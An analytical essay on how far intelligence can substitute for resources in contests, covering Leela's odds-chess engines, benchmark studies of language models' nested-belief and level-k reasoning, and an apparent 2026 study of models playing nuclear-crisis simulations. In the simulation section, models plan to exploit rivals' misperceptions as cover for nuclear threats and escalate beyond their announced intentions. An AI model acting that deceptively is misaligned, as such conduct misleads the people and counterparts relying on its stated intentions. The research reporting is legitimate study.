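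Defenders can also prepare a response that doesn't depend on their own reaction time. In 1995, Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a simple model of missile battles at sea, in which strong enough defences cancel the advantage of firing first. Suppose two fleets have three ships each. Each ship can fire four missiles and intercept two, and two hits will sink it. If one fleet fires first, the other intercepts six of the twelve missiles, and the remaining six sink all three of its ships before they can fire back. If each ship can intercept four missiles instead of two, the defenders stop all twelve.

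Exchanges rely on automatic safeguards because automated trading is too fast for people to supervise. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover when trading resumed.

An intruder can exploit an automatic response because it does the same thing every time. If he knows that a motion sensor locks both doors, he can set it off with a thrown stone every night until the guard gets tired of false alarms and switches it off. But this plan requires him to predict her reaction, so his speed no longer lets him avoid modelling her.

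Speed is least useful against opponents who can wait. Arreguín-Toft begins his study with the 1974 boxing match between George Foreman, the hardest hitter of his generation, and Muhammad Ali. Foreman had practised against nimble partners to prepare for Ali's quick footwork, but Ali leaned back on the ropes, which absorbed much of the force of the punches, until Foreman was exhausted. Ali knocked him out in the eighth round. Similarly, nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines so that the crews can retaliate hours later, however quickly an enemy destroys the missiles on land.

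The intruder may be gone before the guard reaches the door, but she has all of the next day to watch the camera footage and call the police. Speed alone would be enough only if what he took left her unable to respond, or if he could also escape everyone she sent after him.

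## How much material can a model of human play replace in chess?

Nobody can refight a war with half the soldiers, but chess players can replay a game with fewer pieces. When two players are badly mismatched, the stronger one may "give odds" by starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen. This shows how much skill is needed to make up for a given shortage of resources. Players traditionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and they measure skill in Elo points. With equal pieces, a player *d* Elo points ahead should average:

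expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half, so a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal's post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that began with a much larger rating gap. The author, an amateur rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, a chess engine rated about 3549. With equal pieces, the amateur could expect to win about one game in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur lost only one game in ten. They split four games when it started without its bishops. Without a rook, Stockfish won about twenty games before the amateur managed a draw, and the amateur needed about thirty more to win one. When Stockfish started without a knight, the amateur lost every game.

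The amateur tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, the amateur starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. If the two sides exchange all their knights and bishops, the totals fall to 27 and 18 and the lead grows to 50%. titotal concluded that some shortages of resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome. That is surely true of a player with only a king, but Stockfish was a poor choice for finding the limit.

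Three years earlier, in April 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon had beaten Komodo, the 2019 computer world champion, in much the same way. He won 5-1 over six games at knight odds, with 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that about three quarters of the predictions before the match favoured Komodo. Smerdon estimates in *Knight Slays Dragon* that Komodo had an advantage of 900 Elo points, normally enough to score 99.5%.

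Smerdon blundered and lost the first game, then won the other five. He had the extra knight, and he also adapted his play to Komodo. He gave up pawns to exchange queens, and in the last three games he blocked the centre with pawns, which left Komodo few chances for tactics. He found that simplifying the position worked better than looking for the objectively strongest move.

### Why ordinary engines give odds badly

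An ordinary engine chooses its moves assuming strong replies, much as minimax programs do. This does little harm in an even game, because safe moves are usually enough to beat a person eventually. But an engine that starts a piece down is unlikely to win against good replies, so it depends on its opponent making mistakes.

Suppose it can choose between two moves. A quiet move gives it a 15% chance of winning. A trap gives it a 60% chance if the opponent misses the right reply and only 5% if the opponent finds it. If the opponent misses it with probability *m*:

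chance of winning with the trap = 5% + 55% × *m*

The trap is the better move if *m* is above 18%. An engine that assumes perfect replies sets *m* to zero and plays the quiet move, which is right against another engine but may be wrong against a person.

### How Leela's developers changed its assumptions

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine whose volunteer developers publish under the same name. For a given position, its neural network outputs candidate moves and estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. A search then explores possible continuations one position, or node, at a time. The developers adapted the engine to odds games in three steps.

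The first was contempt, a setting they introduced in 2023. The user enters how much weaker the opponent is, and Leela adjusts its estimates of winning, drawing and losing to match. Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* compares this to telling Leela that its opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking how to maximise its winning chances. For knight odds, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) suggested a gap of 250 points. The setting doesn't change which moves the network suggests, and it contains no information about the mistakes people make. It also worked badly when several pieces were missing. According to *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero), the network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board.

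In 2024 the developers began training networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training them on games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and runs the Leela odds bots, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the imitators included Maia 1900, Maia 2200, Elite 1 and Elite 2, which other people had trained on human games, and later some that the Leela group made itself. Each odds network learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games. Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, explained in Kaufman's discussion thread that the imitator always played the same colour, so the network learned to play a piece down with one colour and to play like a person with the other. This helps the search find moves that people are likely to answer badly.

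The third step, in February 2025, changed the search. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) has Leela search each of the opponent's decisions only briefly and then fix its prediction. If the limit is five visits, and the search has tried one reply three times and another twice, Leela then predicts the first reply 60% of the time and the second 40%, even if it later finds that the first reply loses a queen. An ordinary search would mostly stop considering that reply once it found the refutation. Leela thus searches its own moves deeply while modelling an opponent who doesn't. Mcgowan says that a later version mixes in some ordinary search, because Leela had begun to blunder by underestimating its opponents.

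### Results against strong players

The table shows the engine's score in matches against people. All the named opponents are grandmasters.

| Date | Engine | Missing piece | Opponent | Time per player | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Komodo | Knight | Smerdon | 15 min + 10 s a move | 1 of 6 |
| 2021–22 | Komodo Dragon | Knight | Wirig, Perelshteyn and Finegold | 15 min + 10 s | 7 of 21 |
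| March 2024 | Leela with contempt only | Knight | Navara, rated 2669 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3 of 10 |
| 2024 | Leela with an odds network | Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 15 of 18 |
| December 2024 | Leela with an odds network | Knight | Liang, rated about the same as Navara | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 |
| Mid-2025 | Leela with search-contempt | Rook | Nakamura, one of the world's best players | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 |
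| November 2025 | Leela with search-contempt | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 |

*Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) announces the Navara match and lists Komodo Dragon's earlier defeats. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the results against Navara and Liang. The match against Lenderman was unofficial. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura lost at rook odds after losing 14–2 at knight odds. He had expected the larger handicap to help him more.

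The Jerusalem games are the strictest test of whether people can win if they have time to think. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and prevented cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Its performance rating was 2321 overall and 2417 against the nine titled players, although many of its opponents were young and probably underrated. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

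In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games, with Leela starting without its queen and the player without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, when most players had three minutes each and no extra time per move. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. Grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) played more than 400 games under the new limit before Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 in blitz, won 20–14. The next best score was 25–32. In March 2026 a second challenge opened, in which Leela plays without either knight, and Kaufman expected that only a player of about Xiong's level could win it.

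### What is each piece worth?

The developers express each handicap in pawns, counting the loss of the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1:

| Missing piece | Traditional value | Developers' estimate after Jerusalem |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3.0 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 4.0 or slightly more |
| Queen | 9 | 8.0 |

A missing rook matters less than its traditional value suggests because a rook starts in a corner and often does little until late in the game. This helps explain why titotal found rook odds so much harder than two-bishop odds, even though two bishops are traditionally worth only one point more than a rook. The developers think a human would need a rating of about 2400 for a fair match at rook odds with 90 minutes each, or 2600 at knight odds.

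It is harder to say how many pawns a better model of the opponent is worth, because estimates of a pawn's value in Elo differ. Search-contempt improved the bots by about 150 Elo points against people online. The developers had earlier estimated that each point of missing material costs about 70 Elo, which would make the improvement worth about two pawns. But Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight can make up for about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is an international master. At that rate, 150 points are worth only about half a pawn. Extra material also makes up for fewer Elo points among weaker players, who are more likely to lose a piece by accident and with it their advantage.

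The specialised networks seem to have gained more. In the fastest games, Leela scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara with contempt alone and 8 out of 10 against Liang with an odds network. The difference is more than 400 Elo points, or over a pawn even at Kaufman's rate, but sixteen games against two different opponents are too few for a precise figure.

### Did Leela improve because it predicted human mistakes?

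Leela's developers changed several things at once, so better prediction may not explain all of its progress. Greater chess strength is the easiest alternative to rule out. Joshi compared ordinary search with search-contempt at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
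| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond about 800 nodes, an ordinary search made Leela worse at queen odds, because it found the replies that refuted its traps and stopped setting them. With search-contempt, Leela could look further ahead without assuming its opponent could see as far. This is the best evidence that assumptions about the opponent matter, although Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games. Smerdon noticed something similar in 2020, remarking in a comment in *Komodo vs Smerdon*, on his site, that recent versions of Leela were much weaker at odds chess than other engines.

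The effect of practice is harder to separate from the effect of predicting human mistakes. The specialised networks played hundreds of thousands of games with pieces missing, so they learned how to handle such positions as well as how people go wrong in them. To separate the two, the developers would have to train another network on just as many odds games against an opponent that doesn't imitate people. Some of what the networks learned probably works against anyone. Kaufman argues that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. In his tests, the odds bots did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He thinks their advantage is smaller but still clear when the opponent is a traditional engine.

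Some of Leela's other habits look more specific to human opponents. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes how Leela steers games into pawn structures that few people have experience with. Leela also retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, a move that an equally strong engine would probably punish.

Fast games help Leela because people miss more when they have less time. At rook odds, its performance rating was 2909 in blitz against players from the world's top 50, compared with 2321 in slower games in Jerusalem. The developers put the difference at about 600 Elo points, slightly more than the usual gap between the two speeds. But speed can't explain why Komodo Dragon scored only 7 out of 21 at knight odds with 15 minutes a game, while Leela scored 15 out of 18 against Lenderman at the same speed. Newer computers may have helped a little, though Kaufman considers the effect of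 one recent upgrade modest.

Expecting mistakes seems to have made a large difference, and knowing which mistakes people make probably added to it. The published results don't show how much each contributed.

### Predicting mistakes without reading minds

Leela predicts how people will reply to its moves, and it learned to do this from programs that imitate human play. Those programs learned from ordinary human games, which contain little evidence of what anyone expects from an engine that starts without its queen. This is opponent modelling, and a form of exploitation, but it isn't recursive modelling, because Leela doesn't need to represent what a person thinks about Leela.

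Leela's fixed assumptions also have drawbacks. It treats every opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often accepts an early draw by repetition against a weaker player it could have beaten. In the discussion of Kaufman's post on Nakamura, an amateur reported drawing five of fourteen blitz games at rook odds. In some of those games he closed the position and moved his king back and forth until Leela repeated moves too. Xiong said that practising against another Leela bot had helped him win the 2026 challenge. People can learn Leela's habits between games, and Leela doesn't adjust to its opponents' habits until its developers change it.

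### Which advantages exist only in chess?

In chess, both players see the whole board and neither can change the rules. A grandmaster playing Leela can't add a rook, get help from a colleague or stop it from moving, and Leela can't hide its pieces or take control of its opponent's. titotal points out that outside chess, secrets, new technology and betrayal would give the more intelligent side more ways to win, but also that its shortage of resources could be far greater than a missing queen.

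Leela's developers also had an unusually good record of how people play and could test each change in thousands of games without consequences if they lost, whereas an intruder trying a new kind of burglary has neither advantage. The odds bots passed one million online games in December 2025.

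## How well do language models reason about what an opponent thinks?

An intruder who lacks a record of play like the one Leela learned from has to predict a new guard's actions from what the guard wants and knows. Language models can attempt this for any situation that someone describes to them, but doing it well takes several skills. A model may correctly follow a chain of nested beliefs when someone spells it out, yet misread an opponent's past moves or never consider the opponent's beliefs unless told to.

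Researchers first tested models with false-belief stories from psychology. In a typical one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what someone who has only read the label will think is inside. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman showed that an earlier model failed after small changes, such as making the bag transparent. In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 had reached adult performance on questions with several nested mental states. Many of those questions now look easier than their wording suggests.

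### Why many games can't reveal depth

In the door game, a guard who covers A may be at level 1 or level 2, so her choice can't show how many steps of reasoning she took. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes a similar problem in a bargaining game that earlier researchers had used to measure depth in language models. Two players each claim items from a shared pool, and both get nothing if they claim more than it contains. The best reply to any claim is to take everything the other player leaves, so a level-1 player claims whatever a level-0 player leaves, and a level-2 player claims what the level-0 player did.

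Models have probably read the results that economists have published for years on games such as the 11–20 game, so they may be remembering answers instead of working them out. Zhang and Sarkar report that Nie and colleagues (2026) found that models did far worse when random payoff tables replaced well-known games. Georgousis and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs of familiar games and found that models kept choosing the standard answer when it was no longer right. These findings make older results hard to interpret. For example, Kader and Lee (2024) reported that reasoning models took about three steps of reasoning in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, where people took fewer than two, but those games had been in print since 2006.

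Zhang and Sarkar looked for games in which every level up to a maximum *K* leads to a different choice:

choice at level *i* ≠ choice at level *j*, for all *i* < *j* ≤ *K*

They adapted three known games and built a new one for five players:

| Game | Rules | Choices from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
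| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10; both players pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12 (6 each for a tie) | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20; if the demands exceed 20, the lower bidder gets 80% of their demand and the other gets nothing | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a circle choose 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, or 3 for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

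A model could do well in the first three games without reasoning about other players, by noticing that each level adds or subtracts the same amount. This shortcut works less well in the ring game. If both neighbours choose 11, choosing 8 earns 18 with the larger bonus, but choosing 18 earns 21 with the smaller one. A model that keeps subtracting 3 will therefore choose the wrong number at level 4.

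### Reasoning ten levels deep on request

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model faced opponents from level 0 to level 9, so the right answers ranged from level 1 to level 10. In half of the comparison, the instructions described the opponent's level. In the other half, the model could only look at 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. The table gives the range of scores across the four models, using the records with the least randomness:

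| Game | Exact level, when told | Exact level, from past moves | Within one level, from past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 81–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 77.5–89.5% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |

When the instructions gave the opponent's level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game, mostly because it stopped one level short when the target was above level 4. Every model's answers were within one level of the target more than 80% of the time in every game. The mistakes came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps. The individual steps in Sonnet's written reasoning were almost always correct, and all four models usually acted on the beliefs they had written down.

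Ten levels is far more than the one to three that people use in unfamiliar games, but the comparison overstates the models' ability. For opponents above level 3, the instructions named the level, explained that each level best-responds to the one below and described level 0. A player can follow such a rule from level 0 up while remembering only the latest answer, as Arad and Rubinstein pointed out about people. The ring results suggest that the models carried out the steps, since guessing a constant pattern would have failed there, but they don't show that a model can keep ten people's different beliefs separate.

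Still, an attacker may not need to do that. An intruder who already knew the guard was at level 3 would only have to calculate the right door, though in practice he would rarely know the guard's level.

### Inferring an opponent's depth from past moves

The models scored poorly at working out an opponent's level for themselves, especially in the Nash demand game, though the scoring probably makes them look worse than they were.

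Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with a version of quantal response, the rule from security games in which players make costly mistakes less often. They then counted an answer as correct only if it was the best reply to the opponent's intended move. In the Nash demand game, a level-3 opponent intends to demand 17, which makes 16 the correct answer. The formula implies that this opponent actually demands 17 only 44% of the time and usually demands less otherwise. A player who demands 16 will then often get nothing. Working out the average payoffs from the same formula shows that other choices would have earned more:

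| Opponent | Answer scored as correct | A choice that pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Nash demand, level 3 | 16, earning 5.7 | 13, earning 9.4 |
| Nash demand, level 0 | 19, earning 1.7 | 10, earning 9.0 |
| All-pay auction, level 3 | 4, earning 5.0 | 5, earning 5.9 |
| Modified 11–20, level 9 | 50, earning 68.3 | 70, earning 70.0 |

This fits the pattern of errors. In the auction, the better bid is one level from the "correct" one, and models were usually within one level. In the Nash demand game, the better demand can be three or more levels from the "correct" one, and models were almost never that far from it. Against level-9 opponents in the modified 11–20 game, the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Choosing 70 earns more than the "correct" answer, but Zhang and Sarkar describe it as falling back to the level-0 default even though the models had identified the opponent almost exactly.

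The accuracy figures don't show whether the models noticed the randomness and allowed for it, or reached a profitable answer for a bad reason. But a score below 3% is weak evidence that they can't learn from behaviour, because a player who used the records perfectly could also have scored very low. In the modified 11–20 game, where a level-3 opponent makes the intended choice about 95% of the time, the models did about as well from past moves as from a description, and Sonnet did much better. With noisier records, accuracy fell and the models' actions no longer matched their stated beliefs.

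A guard's past moves would probably be noisier than any of these records, because she has reasons to change position that have nothing to do with intruders. It would also be hard to watch a building for thirty nights without being noticed.

### Keeping track of who knows what

Games of this kind test nested beliefs with little story. Predicting what a real guard will do also requires tracking what she has seen, what she knows others have seen, and what she has been wrong about. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests of this ability counted the beliefs mentioned in a question instead of checking whether the story made those beliefs differ.

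Suppose a manager puts the vault key in a drawer while the guard and a cleaner watch together. Later she moves the key to a safe, and only the cleaner sees this. Where does the cleaner think the guard thinks the key is? The second move determines where the cleaner thinks the key is (the safe), and the first determines where he thinks the guard thinks it is (the drawer). Because two separate events matter, You and colleagues give the question an "effective order" of two. If the guard and the cleaner had watched the second move together, that event alone would have determined both beliefs, and the same question would have had an effective order of one.

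To calculate the effective order, they break a question into successive parts, such as "what does the cleaner think?" and "what does the cleaner think the guard thinks?" They then find the latest event that settles each part and count the different events. A fourth-order question has an effective order of four only if it depends on four different events.

Most of the hardest questions in older benchmarks did not meet this standard. The share that did was 36.2% in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM, which was presented as a test of fourth-order beliefs. A model could also get 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions right by answering a shorter question or naming the object's real location. You et al. also checked the test behind Street et al.'s claim of adult-level performance. Its top-level questions were described as sixth-order, but that count included the person answering, and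 their average effective order was only two. A language model did the labelling for this part of the audit, so these numbers are less certain than the rest.

Effective order rules out one way a question can look deeper than it is, but it doesn't measure how hard the question is to answer. A person might find a question with one long, confusing event harder than a question with three simple events, and You and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't establish how much reasoning an answer requires.

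### HOPTOM's results for models and people

You and colleagues built a new benchmark, HOPTOM, from 100 invented interactions involving things like secret observation, deception and late arrivals. They wrote each one as both a story and a dialogue, with a question at each order from one to five that had full effective order. Four models then answered: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives their average accuracy under several conditions, and that of 20 people:

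| Accuracy (%) by order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models answering directly | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Models told to reason step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Models with a separate solver | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| Models with extended thinking | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| Extended thinking and the solver | – | – | – | 83.2 | 85.8 |
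| People, without rereading | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The fall from 73.5% to 20.0% shows that the models answered deep questions badly when they had to reply straight away. They can do better with extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. This tripled their fourth-order accuracy.

The answer format also mattered for Claude Opus 5.5, whose accuracy on the stories rose from 34.0% on open questions to 92.4% when it could choose from seven options. Some of this gain may have little to do with beliefs, because options let a model eliminate wrong answers. But GPT-6 Sol gained less than three percentage points from the same options, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost six. Claude's low score on open questions may partly reflect how it produces an answer rather than what it can work out.

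People found the test hard too, but they read three stories each and couldn't look back while answering, whereas the models had the whole text available. Each human percentage comes from only 60 answers, so the 6.7% at fourth order means four correct answers. People did better at third order than at second, which suggests that the details of the three stories mattered. The results therefore don't establish that models are better than people at following beliefs, though they suggest that few people could follow four nested beliefs from memory, which may limit guards as well as intruders.

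When the models were wrong, they often answered a simpler question than the one asked. You et al. examined this in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, whose internal workings are open to researchers. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's mistakes and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a question about a shorter chain of beliefs. The researchers then blocked the models from using particular paragraphs and found that most of these mistakes relied on evidence about the wrong person's point of view. In those cases, blocking the paragraph that settled the shorter question had the largest effect on the answer, and blocking the paragraph that settled the full question made almost no difference.

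HOPTRACE moves part of the reasoning from the language model to an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and lists each event, who saw it and who knew that they had seen it. The program then searches the list for the latest event that settles the question. On the written stories, this method beat the best competing prompting method by 22 points on fourth-order questions and 38.5 points on fifth-order ones. Given correct lists for 90 of the questions, the program answered all of them correctly, compared with 73.1% when models wrote the lists. Most of the remaining difficulty is therefore in recording who knew what.

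A language model's unaided answers may understate what an AI system could do in a contest if the system can also keep notes and run programs. The system would still need accurate information about events. HOPTOM's stories mention every event that matters, whereas an intruder would have to find out what a guard had seen. The questions also cover only what people believe, which isn't always enough to predict what they will do. A guard who correctly believes the key is in the safe could still respond in several ways.

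### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested models in a contest with no human players, where they had to use their beliefs about a rival. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, a model went through three stages:

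- It assessed the crisis, its own abilities and its rival's, including how well the rival could predict its moves.
- It forecast the rival's next action.
- It announced what it intended to do, then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. A model that escalated further than its rival generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model had chosen. The rival saw the result but didn't know it was an accident.

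These accidents produced some of the clearest reasoning about beliefs. In one game, Claude noted that its rival didn't know an earlier escalation had been accidental and "may interpret this as part of a calculated escalation strategy". It planned to use that misunderstanding as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Gemini planned to exploit a rival's mistaken impression that Gemini took more risks than it did. Both models were reasoning about what a rival believed they intended, which is second-order theory of mind.

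The instructions for the first stage required each model to assess, every turn, how well its rival predicted its moves and judged its credibility, although Payne describes such assessments as unprompted. The games are good evidence that models can apply nested reasoning to a changing situation when asked, but much weaker evidence that they would do so unasked. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and cunning, which may explain some of Gemini's remarks about using unpredictability as a tool. GPT-5.2 never adopted that strategy, though, so the role didn't determine how every model played.

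### Were the models' predictions accurate?

Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and measured how far each forecast was from the rival's actual move:

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
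| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne counts a forecast within 50 points as exact. This standard is generous at the lower end of the scale, where every non-nuclear escalation, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, lies between 3 and 100. A model that always forecast a limited border incursion (50 points) would count as exactly right about all of them. At the nuclear end, most neighbouring actions are at least 100 points apart, so a model usually has to forecast the right action to count as exact.

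The accuracy table also lacks a simple benchmark. Predicting that the rival will repeat its last move requires no theory of mind, and it might do fairly well in a game where most turns resemble the one before. Claude forecast best and won the most games against the other models, 8 out of 12, but it also escalated readily. With only three models, it is impossible to tell how much its forecasts contributed to its wins.

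The forecasts failed most seriously when a rival changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models. When there was a deadline, it became far more aggressive as defeat approached and won six of eight. In one 12-turn game, Claude had a large lead by turn 11. It noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still forecast only a demonstration blast. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

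Gemini made a similar mistake. It observed that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, and forecast a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. An accident then turned those strikes into all-out nuclear war, which Gemini could not have predicted.

Both models had described the danger in words, but their forecasts in effect just extrapolated from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint. A model's written analysis of an opponent may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will predict or do.

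These rivals were all language models, and people may be harder or easier for a model to predict. Models trained on much of the same text might share habits that help them anticipate one another. But people have written a great deal about how they behave in a crisis, while GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines was probably new to its opponents.

### Do models think about an opponent without being asked?

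Zhang and Sarkar's experiments provide more direct evidence on this. When models could see only past moves, nothing in the instructions mentioned levels or what the opponent might be thinking. The researchers recorded how often each model's reasoning nonetheless described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice, and compared its accuracy in those runs with the rest:

| Model | Accuracy in runs that mentioned the opponent's reasoning | Accuracy in other runs | Share of runs that mentioned it |
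|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 21.4% | 10.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.6% | 15.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 29.6% | 12.4% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 19.3% | 6.0% |

Every model did better in the runs that mentioned the opponent's reasoning, but this doesn't show that such reasoning helped, because the researchers didn't control when models used it. Models may have used it more often when the past moves were clear or the game was easy. The scoring may also have favoured it, since a model that reasons in levels is more likely to give the answer for a particular level, which counts as correct even when another choice would earn more. Across all runs, Sonnet mentioned the opponent's reasoning least but had the highest accuracy, about 21% compared with 17% or 18% for the others. Researchers could settle whether this reasoning helps by telling models to consider the opponent's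 expectations in a random half of the runs and scoring every run by what the model earned.

Akata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a game in which both players wanted to choose the same option but each preferred a different one. Its partner alternated between the two options. GPT-4 could predict this pattern when the researchers asked what the partner would do next, but it didn't use the prediction when choosing and kept picking its own favourite. It coordinated much better when they asked it to predict the partner's move before each choice.

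Payne's games suggest that asking for a prediction doesn't always solve this. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually escalated further than it had announced. Every turn, the other models saw a record of Claude's last five announcements and actions, but Payne reports that they failed to adapt to the pattern. GPT-5.2 took the mismatch as a sign that Claude couldn't control its escalation, and didn't consider that Claude might be exceeding its announcements on purpose.

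None of these studies estimated how a model's depth of reasoning changes during repeated play, whereas people in the Mod game reasoned more deeply against opponents they knew to be sophisticated. Language models can take more reasoning steps than people when told to, but they have not been shown to recognise when an opponent calls for more or fewer steps.

Defenders gain little protection if models often reason about opponents only when prompted, because anyone using a model against them can tell it to do so. It is harder to fix a model whose forecasts don't account for its own warnings. For example, the model might give an intruder an excellent explanation of why tonight's guard could behave differently, then recommend using the same door as last time.

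## Can people be influenced by a system that does not model their minds?

Suppose a man called Steve believes that any red light blinking before nine in the morning is a message from God telling him to give more to charity. One fundraiser knows this and flashes a red lamp outside Steve's window at eight. A second fundraiser doesn't know about the belief, but he has seen in his records that Steve gives about a fifth more on days when he sees such a light, so he flashes a lamp too, and Steve gives both fundraisers the same amount.

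The second fundraiser influences Steve without any theory of mind. A program could do the same by learning which outputs lead people to take which actions. It wouldn't need to classify any output as a lie or any result as a change of belief.

A system that does not model minds might even find ways to influence people that someone who thinks about beliefs would miss. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, before asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 after it stopped at 65. Presumably nobody believed the wheel's number was evidence about the UN's membership, so someone predicting the guesses only from people's beliefs would have expected the wheel to make no difference.

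### When would the two fundraisers disagree?

Their predictions differ when something changes that the records don't cover, like the headphones that kept the guard from hearing the intruder rattle door B. If Steve finds the fundraiser holding the lamp, the first fundraiser will expect him to stop giving, but the second will find out only after he has stopped.

The second fundraiser may also have mistaken a coincidence for a cause. Perhaps the red light was on a rubbish lorry that always comes the day after Steve is paid, in which case flashing a lamp will achieve nothing. The fundraiser can check by flashing the lamp on mornings chosen at random. If Steve donates more on those mornings, the fundraiser will know that the light causes the donations, but still won't know why.

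The first fundraiser can be wrong too, because people often misjudge why they act. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the rightmost pair. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Steve may sincerely credit God when in fact the light only wakes him early enough to walk past a collection box. The second fundraiser's records would be equally good either way.

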